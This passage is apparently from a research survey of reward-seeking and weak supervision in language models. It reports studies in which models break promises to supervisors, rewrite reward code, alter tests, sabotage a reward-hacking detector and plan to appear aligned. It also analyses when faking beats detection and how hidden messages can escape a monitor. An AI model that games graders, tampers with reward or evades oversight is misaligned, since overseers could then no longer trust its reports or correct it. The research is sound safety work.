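5. They trained a second copy, from the same starting point, on documents with the two preferences swapped.
6. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one used comprehensions.

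The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer. If they also described AI models acting on those preferences, the copies might simply imitate what they had read. The prompts for the programming tasks don't mention the preferences, so each copy has to recall them.

Two more features were whether code used single or double quotation marks and whether it caught errors or let the program fail. Besides the grader and the leadership, the documents covered two other authorities: the users of language models, and European Union law, represented by a made-up regulation. The researchers expected the regulation to have the least influence on a model, which made it a useful comparison.

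### Why one belief is not enough

An early version of the method, which taught the model only one authority's preference, failed a simple check. Højmark and colleagues had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. A sound test should have told these versions apart, but each changed its style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

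The models' reasoning showed why. The version that aimed to please the leadership read about an EU regulation requiring comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also affect a model that only wanted to help users, since it might reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward. Giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences blocks the inference, because the model then has direct information about what each wants.

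With paired beliefs, the method identified all three versions on short Python tasks. For instance, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than in the reverse case. On the other three tests, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the extra training did move it towards users. This is plausible, but if so, a change in a model's score is better evidence than the score itself.

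### How to compute the log-odds gap

Suppose a model uses comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader prefers them and the leadership prefers loops, and 30% of the time when the preferences are reversed. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a difference of 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative difference, and a model that ignored both would have a difference of about zero.

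Percentage points are a poor measure for a behaviour that a model almost always or almost never shows, because the rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

For rates of 80% and 30%, Δ is ln 4 − ln 0.43, or about 2.2. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as 1.65, compared with 0.16 for a rise from 50% to 54%.

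The logarithm is infinite at 0% and 100%, so they estimate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of answers with the feature and n is the number of valid answers. A copy that never uses a comprehension in 300 answers gets a rate of 1/302 instead of zero. They then average Δ over the three style features.

### Results from the o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to raise o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of conflict. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Ten of these also posed a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

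The gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of a real increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the preference for users over EU law probably rose too.

In the individual tests, the preference for the grader over the user clearly rose on the short Python tasks, but it more likely fell than rose on coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas.

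A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In their promise test, a model has to finish a coding task that requires a restricted tool. To get the access it needs, it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the log-odds formula to the reported rates.

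| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards task completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had learned the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only those trials might have concluded that the model was honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, produced the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

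The rates before the extra training complicate this result. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so learning that the grader rewards task completion changed little, and nearly all of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader. The early checkpoint's rates of 40% and 24% therefore don't show how often it would normally break a promise. The comparison between copies is more reliable because both read about honesty.

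The models sought reward without gaming or tampering. They acted on false beliefs about the grader, so they weren't exploiting a flaw in a real reward function, and they didn't interfere with a reward channel. The experiment can't show whether they valued reward for itself or as a means to something else. It also doesn't settle Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce a model that tries to influence the reward signal itself.

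### Other explanations for the rising gap

Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, so better recall could explain part of the increase. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each comparison involving the grader. But this left very few answers to compare. On each of the ten tests with a moral choice, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.

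Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since the increase also appeared among answers of similar length. A model that has become better at programming may associate code more closely with graders than with company leaders, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is also closely associated with code, but they haven't done so.

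The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the promise test doesn't measure how the released version of o3 behaves. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. If researchers applied it to a new model and found no reward-seeking, they wouldn't know whether the model lacked the tendency or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

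### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests. Both models learned to pass by altering the tests. This is reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the tests were part of the reward function. Redwood then gave the two models to Højmark and colleagues.

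The models that had learned to cheat were more sensitive than the originals to beliefs about the grader. On the short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when it preferred loops, averaged over the three other authorities. After it learned to cheat, the difference was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. Staff at Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward-seeker of the two.

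The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering them wouldn't explain why the models also adopted the grader's preferences about lists. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. However, the figures of 33 and 86 points are for one style feature on one test, and the results for Kimi K2.5 were less consistent. On the promise test, some of its gaps were small or favoured another authority over the grader. Results from two models also don't show how much cheating a model has to learn before its wider behaviour changes.

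### Grader awareness inside Claude models

A model's internal activity can show that it is attending to a grader even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for such activity during reinforcement learning. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded the activity at 50 random points in each. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader or a scoring rubric.

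In about 5% of the episodes, the model showed signs of being aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. In 0.5%, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader, but this figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

Anthropic doesn't regard these rates as precise. The decoding tool can produce made-up content. The 50 points also cover only a small part of each episode, so the true rate of unspoken awareness could be higher. The figures are averages over training and may not describe the finished model.

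Early versions of Opus 4.8 sometimes discussed graders openly. While adding a post to a business's social media scheduler, one version listed what "the grader" would probably check, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic notes that the early reasoning implied a model that put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. Anthropic found no clear examples of such open speculation in the final model and reports that it made fewer misleading claims about finished work.

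A model may represent the grader without that representation affecting its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, tests for an effect by suppressing the representation. The researchers used a different version of the model from the one released. They first sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the graders, which were also language models. Unspoken grader awareness was more common in the environments with easily exploited graders, and it increased during training. Signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader appeared almost only in those environments.

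To suppress the awareness, the researchers used a technique called steering. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of a phrase about an assistant writing code, and again at the end of phrases in which the assistant would also be graded or was exploiting a judge. The difference between the recordings gave a direction in that activity that corresponds roughly to thinking about a grader. They then pushed the activity away from this direction while the model worked on coding tasks from the high-risk environments, gently enough to leave the quality of its output almost unchanged.

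Steering made the model less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for the model's behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers used the phrase that referred most specifically to exploiting a judge's taste in style. The content of the solutions seemed mostly unchanged, though the researchers didn't measure this. They saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

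This is evidence of reward-seeking from a model's internals, because a representation of the grader affected the model's behavior. It doesn't show tampering, but some of the behavior was a mild form of gaming, since the graders rewarded habits of presentation that users may not want.

Grader awareness was much lower in transcripts of the model's ordinary use inside Anthropic, which suggests that something about the training environments prompted it. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the three habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts. Steering the model towards grader awareness would have tested more directly whether it makes a model more willing to cheat, but the researchers didn't do this.

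### An early experiment on reward tampering

None of the Claude or o3 results involve a model changing its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested for this by giving an early Claude model a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the first tasks, the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views or flattering their work. In later ones, it earned reward by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The final task gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model was not trained on that task, so any tampering there had to generalise from milder cheating.

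After the full series, the model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45, it also changed tests that might have revealed the rewrite. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. A rate of 0.14% would have produced about 137 cases, so chance does not credibly explain the difference. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

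This was tampering in the strict sense. It is also relevant to the dispute about exploration, because rewarding the model for lesser forms of cheating led it to attempt a more serious one for the first time.

The experiment doesn't show why the model tampered. It may have wanted reward, or it may have learned to alter any file that prevented a good result. The researchers also designed the tasks to lead towards tampering, but the rate stayed very low, which Turner cites in defence of his view. The result shows that the generalisation is possible, but not how often it would happen when training a current model.

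### How learned reward hacking generalises

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tests, using either synthetic documents or prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude and knew were vulnerable to such cheating. "Reward hacking" here means passing the tests without solving the problem, sometimes by interfering with the process that runs them.

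As the model learned to hack, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project that included a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked about its goals, in half of its responses its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned while pursuing other aims. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent.

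Changing the training prompt to describe hacking as acceptable in that setting did more, reducing later misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. Because the reward for hacking was the same with either prompt, the misalignment seems to have depended largely on whether the model learned to see itself as breaking the rules.

The cheating was mostly gaming, though some cases were close to tampering because they interfered with how the tests ran. A model might sabotage a hacking detector to earn more reward, or because it has a general idea of itself as badly behaved. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, but the effect of the permissive prompt fits the second better, since a model that only pursued reward would do so with either prompt. Because the study started from a model that already knew about the exploits, it can't show how often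 a model would discover them by itself and then generalise in this way.

### Rewarding misbehaviour in models with a trained character

Developers now often train a model to follow a written account of the character they want, known as a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this protects a model when later training rewards it for breaking its own rules. The constitution required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether the model had learned the constitution. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it had followed the rules.

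After character training, the models adopted the unusual preferences and gave fewer harmful answers. The researchers then rewarded some of them for answering harmful requests, but only when a request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. The share of such requests to which the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps of training. The models with a trained character had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the figure to 65% after 120 steps.

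The character training had a larger effect on how the models reasoned. The models with a trained character preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a weapon was small. The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

This part of the study shows neither gaming nor tampering, since the researchers intended to reward the harmful answers and the reward function worked as designed. It doesn't show reward-seeking either, because the researchers measured how the models reasoned about their rules and didn't vary the models' beliefs about the grader.

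A second group of models received reward in coding environments that were easy to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues tested them on programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or writing special cases for the tests. On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a trained character also learned to cheat, even when the researchers mixed in questions that rewarded following the constitution. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, though, they cheated only about half as often as the original model.

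In one of the two sets of coding tests, automated monitors caught less of the cheating by the models with a trained character. Those models seemed to cheat on problems where cheating was harder to detect. The study didn't test whether they chose those problems for that reason, so they may not have been trying to hide it.

The coding results show gaming but suggest that it spreads less widely than MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Severe misalignment on unrelated questions stayed near zero after both kinds of training, and the character-trained models were barely more likely to lie after learning to answer harmful requests. However, the two studies used different models and environments. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model, trained it once on each version of the constitution, and made cheating possible in every coding environment in the second experiment. Their results don't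 show how a larger model would respond if cheating earned reward only occasionally.

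## Whether a weaker supervisor's signal can define good behaviour

Suppose the reward channel is secure and the agent does nothing except maximise the reward its supervisor chooses to give. Reward could then replace a definition of good behaviour if, for any behaviour people want, a supervisor less capable than the agent could send a signal that produces that behaviour when the agent maximises it.

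Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward signal always exists. The signal rewards the agent every few steps if it has behaved as its user would want throughout its history so far. As long as at least one such history is possible, an agent that maximises this reward will behave well. The argument is correct, but all the difficulty lies in deciding which histories qualify. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model may be unable to learn this reward function, or even to represent it. A weak supervisor faces a more basic obstacle, because some good and bad histories may look the same to them.

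### Behaviours the supervisor cannot tell apart

A supervisor must give the same reward for any two behaviours they can't tell apart, just as an observer must give the same reward for a real apricot and a wax one that looks identical. If one behaviour is good and the other bad, no reward rule can make the good one optimal without making the bad one optimal too. Setting rewards partly at random doesn't help, because both behaviours still have the same chance of earning each reward. If the bad behaviour is quicker or more reliable, an agent that maximises reward will prefer it.

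The observer in the wax apricot example lacks evidence, but a supervisor can also have all the evidence and be unable to use it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer can read every line but may not be able to tell whether the program is safe to run. As agents become more capable, they produce more work of this kind, so a supervisor who has not improved can tell good behaviour from bad in fewer cases.

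The limit matters only when one behaviour in a pair is good and the other is bad. A supervisor who can tell who won a game of Go doesn't have to understand how the agent chose its moves.

### Penalties when the supervisor catches only some fakes

Usually the supervisor catches some bad work and misses the rest. An obvious response is to punish what they catch.

Suppose honest work on a task earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.7. The agent can also fake the work. A fake earns 1 if it passes and loses 2 if the supervisor catches it, so a fake that passes with probability q earns an average of q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2. Faking therefore earns more than honest work on average when q is above 0.9.

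A heavier penalty raises the threshold, and so does greater skill at the honest task:

| Penalty for a fake that the supervisor catches | Faking pays above this pass rate, if honest work succeeds 70% of the time | The same, if honest work succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 96.7% |
| 9 | 97% | 99% |
| 29 | 99% | 99.7% |

In general, let h be the chance that honest work succeeds, d the chance that the supervisor catches a fake, and L the penalty. Faking pays when

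d(1 + L) < 1 − h.

Growing ability can shrink both sides. Suppose the penalty stays at 2 while the agent's honest success rate rises from 70% to 90%, and the supervisor's chance of catching its fakes falls from 20% to 2%. At first the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.3, so honest work earns more reward. Later the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.1, so faking earns more, even though the agent has become better at doing the work properly. People also tend to give more capable agents harder tasks, which keeps h from rising.

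A supervisor whose judgement doesn't improve can still raise the penalty. If honest work succeeds 70% of the time, the penalty must be above 29 when the chance of detection is 1% and above 299 when it is 0.1%, and no penalty is large enough when the chance is zero.

Heavy penalties also fall on honest work that the supervisor mistakes for a fake. Suppose the supervisor catches 1% of fakes but wrongly condemns 2% of honest work, with a penalty of 29. Honest work then earns an average reward of about 0.11 and faked work 0.70, and raising the penalty widens the difference. Punishment can deter faking only if the supervisor catches fakes more often than they condemn honest work.

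A model-free learner also learns slowly from rare penalties. If the supervisor catches 1% of fakes, there is a 60% chance that it will miss all of the agent's first 50, and training reinforces each fake it misses.

Occasional thorough checks can keep the chance of detection from falling to zero. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies policies that use the score from a weak check to accept an answer, reject it, or send it to a strong but resource-intensive check. If a supervisor sends a random 1% of all work to a strong check that exposes every fake, d can't fall below 1%, however convincing the fakes look to the weak check. Sending only low-scoring work would be less safe, because an agent could avoid the strong check by learning to score well on the weak one. But random checks work only if somebody has a check that the agent's fakes can't pass. This calculation also treats each task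 separately, whereas an agent that plans ahead might work honestly only until it can take control of the reward channel.

### Why a smarter supervisor may not be enough

Paul Christiano has studied an easier problem, known as reward engineering, in which the supervisor is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. The supervisor can examine a transcript of the agent's behaviour for as long as necessary, then must give the agent a reward between 0 and 1. The supervisor has to choose these rewards so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions.

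If the supervisor knows more than the agent about whether an action is good, simple grading should work. The agent can't predict the supervisor's mistakes, so its best guess about the grade is also its best guess about what is good. But the agent knows how it produced its action, and even a smarter supervisor may not.

Some bad acts are easier to do than to detect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that writes novels. The system may be much less intelligent than its human supervisor and still be able to copy an existing book, reworded just enough to defeat a text search. A person who put the two books side by side would see the copying at once, but to rule out copying, the supervisor would have to check every book the system might have used, and the system needs only one.

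In their other example, one system draws pictures of cats, and another has to make sure that the pictures carry no hidden messages. The least significant digits of the colour values in an honest picture are random, but the drawing system can replace them with a message encrypted for a third party. Without that party's private key, the encrypted message looks just as random, so the supervising system has no practical way to reward only honest pictures, however intelligent it is.

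Christiano also considered having the agent imitate the supervisor instead of earning its approval. In his example, the supervisor stacks blocks quickly and rarely knocks the tower over. A clumsier agent should work slowly, but the supervisor never does, so an imitator is more likely to stack quickly and fail. Inferring a reward function from the supervisor's behaviour has a related weakness, because a supervisor who always builds a perfect tower gives no evidence about whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one.

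He also suggests having the agent submit a report with each piece of work, such as a list of books that its novel draws on. This gives the agent conflicting incentives, because an honest report can lower the novel's grade. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody knows what form such a report should take to expose plagiarism, hidden messages and kinds of misconduct that the designers never thought of.

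### When checking is easier than doing

Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. Leike and colleagues compare reward modelling to NP, a class of computer science problems whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every large map, but anyone can check a proposed trip through 100 towns by following 100 roads. A supervisor can therefore reward correct routes without being able to find them. Most researchers believe that solving such problems is inherently harder than checking a solution, though nobody has proved it.

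This advantage depends on what the agent has to show. It can prove that a map contains a route by giving one, but there may be no equally short proof that a map has none. The claim that a program has no flaws is also a claim of absence, as is the claim that a book is original, which means that no earlier book matches it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no answer may be no easier to check than to produce. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to find.

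A weak supervisor works best when checking formal proofs. A program such as Lean, which checked the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, applies fixed rules to each step of a proof. Without any insight into the problem, it can certify results that the people who built it could not find. If an agent's reward depended on passing this check and the checker had no bugs, making the agent more capable would only increase the number of valid proofs it found.

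The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people intended. For example, a theorem that some method finds round trips quickly needs definitions of a round trip and of one step of computation. If the definition of a step carelessly allowed unlimited work, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, though they are usually much shorter than the proof.

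Most work has no formal statement to check. A novel or a course of therapy can be bad in ways that nobody has listed, and a program can meet its specification without doing what its users need. Even for mathematics and science problems, checking the final answer doesn't check how the model reached it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that some models quickly reached high training rewards by giving correct answers with reasoning that didn't justify them, and then failed to generalise. Other models improved more slowly and learned reasoning that carried over to new problems. The failing models generalised without a stronger reward signal if they were first trained on explicit reasoning, but not if they were first trained on the same prompts without the reasoning.

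### Students that outperform weaker teachers

A strong model can sometimes learn to do a task better than the weaker supervisor who trains it. Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, studied this by letting small language models stand in for people and large ones for the superhuman systems that people may one day supervise:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, which made it the teacher.
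2. The teacher labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement over the teacher divided by the improvement it would have shown if trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

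The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles varied, and students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. On the task closest to this topic, learning to act as a reward model for a chatbot, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against the students' predictions.

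These successes don't support the claim that good behaviour is whatever maximises the weak signal. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. A student that copies every label agrees with the teacher 100% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. A student that is always right agrees with the teacher only 70% of the time, so it scores much lower than the copier when graded by the teacher's labels. A student can beat its teacher only by not copying some of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training on the labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

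Their experiments showed signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it began learning the teacher's mistakes. But larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

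Later theory makes the role of disagreement explicit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an earlier result of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that has to be small. If the teacher's error is 5, the misfit 2 and ε 0.5, the student's error is at most 3.5. If the student copies its teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the formula guarantees no improvement.

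Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student might fail to copy its teacher's errors, and in each, something has to stop the student from fitting the teacher's signal fully. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the student is unable to fit the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simple model of learning in which the student and teacher can represent exactly the same functions, but the student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training the student for too long.

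Whether the student filters out an error depends on the student as well as the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that can learn some patterns but not others. The student picks up errors that follow a pattern it can learn and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

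Li and Cai also construct two possible worlds in which the inputs and the teachers' labels are identical and only the correct answers differ. A student trained by one of the teachers has a squared error 1 higher than that teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world the student is in, though some labels known to be correct could. A weak signal alone therefore can't show when a student should depart from it.

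The best recent results come from searching for better ways to depart from the weaker supervisor's signal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem, using a half-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter model as the student. On a task of predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The Claude agents recovered 97% after another five days.

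One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that gives consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. The pattern doesn't show which end of its scale means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then gives much less weight to labels that conflict with the pattern. Another method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the student's own prediction. Both methods treat the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer rather than as its definition.

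The methods didn't always transfer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the most effective one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the next best made coding performance worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system produced no statistically significant improvement. Throughout their search, the agents received scores based on the correct answers, which nobody could provide for work that humans can't judge. Some agents gamed the scores. One ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

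Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors than the student models in the experiments did. Those students may have had no existing concept of a smaller model's mistakes, whereas a model trained on human writing knows a lot about human mistakes. Some models already act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, as the experiments on o3 showed.

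### Models trained to please human raters

People who rate a model's answers usually have little time and miss some errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such ratings makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used automatic substitutes. For example, they rewarded the second model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

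People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval of the answers by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and of the programs by 14 points, but hardly improved accuracy. The share of wrong outputs they accepted also rose, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The question-answering model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

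Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions did not receive the stories as input, so they had no basis for preferring a true answer to a false one with an equally convincing argument. The model being trained received only parts of the stories, and in about 86–88% of cases the part it received didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

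When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the two story experiments, and without human judges. They didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30% of its problem descriptions had also been cut short.

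Together, the two studies suggest that training against a judge improves accuracy when the judge has the means to recognise a right answer, but may only make answers more persuasive when it doesn't. Chandna and colleagues restored information that the designers could easily have provided, but there may be no such simple fix when the work is beyond the supervisor's abilities. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

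### Helping the supervisor to judge

A supervisor who can't detect a difference alone may be able to detect it with help. For example, if an assistant finds the original of a plagiarised novel and puts the matching passages side by side, the supervisor can spot the copying by comparing them, without having to search for the source.

Debate applies this idea by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that only the debaters had read, though the judges could see quotations that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate, and judges that were language models improved from 48% to 76%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues'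 reward models also lacked the stories, but they had no opposing debater or verified quotations to make up for it. The debate result is encouraging, but each question had one correct answer that short quotations could help to establish, and it's less clear what a debater could quote to show that a million-line program is safe.

An assistant trained to write critiques did less well in experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The human researchers adjusted four methods, one of which used reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to criticise answers for the weak one. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on the preference task.

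Leike and colleagues propose extending such help step by step, in a scheme they call recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps the user judge a more capable agent, which helps with the next, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so the user can train the assistants first.

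The scheme requires evaluating work to be easier than producing it at every step. The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, because the next agent may sacrifice whatever nobody evaluates. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the best-scoring novel may be a copy. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions, but they leave open whether errors build up from one step to the next. If each step preserved 95% of the accuracy of the one before, ten steps would leave about 60%. The scheme could still work if the agents corrected one another's mistakes, but the proposal doesn't show whether they would.

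### Rewards that mix ends with beliefs about means

A supervisor can also mislead an agent by rewarding steps towards a goal as if they were part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant can't tell from this choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them only for her health. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

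They show how much damage this confusion can do in an environment with three states: an ordinary state that is slow to leave, a stepping stone, and a goal. The true rewards are 0 in the ordinary state, −1 on the stepping stone and a large number at the goal. The agent returns to the ordinary state after reaching the goal, but it can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the ordinary state. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 per round, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the supervisor then mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for the stepping stone. Going round now earns 105 per round, or 1.05 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 1.01 for the stepping stone has the same effect,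 even though the goal is worth about a hundred times as much.

This mistake can arise from a common way of learning rewards. When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed for the future. The usual algorithm assumes they are judging only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the algorithm learns the value of each state instead of its reward. The apricot machine's value is already close to 1 while it holds an apricot just above the plate, so a machine trained on such comparisons could earn reward for hovering there and never put the apricot down.

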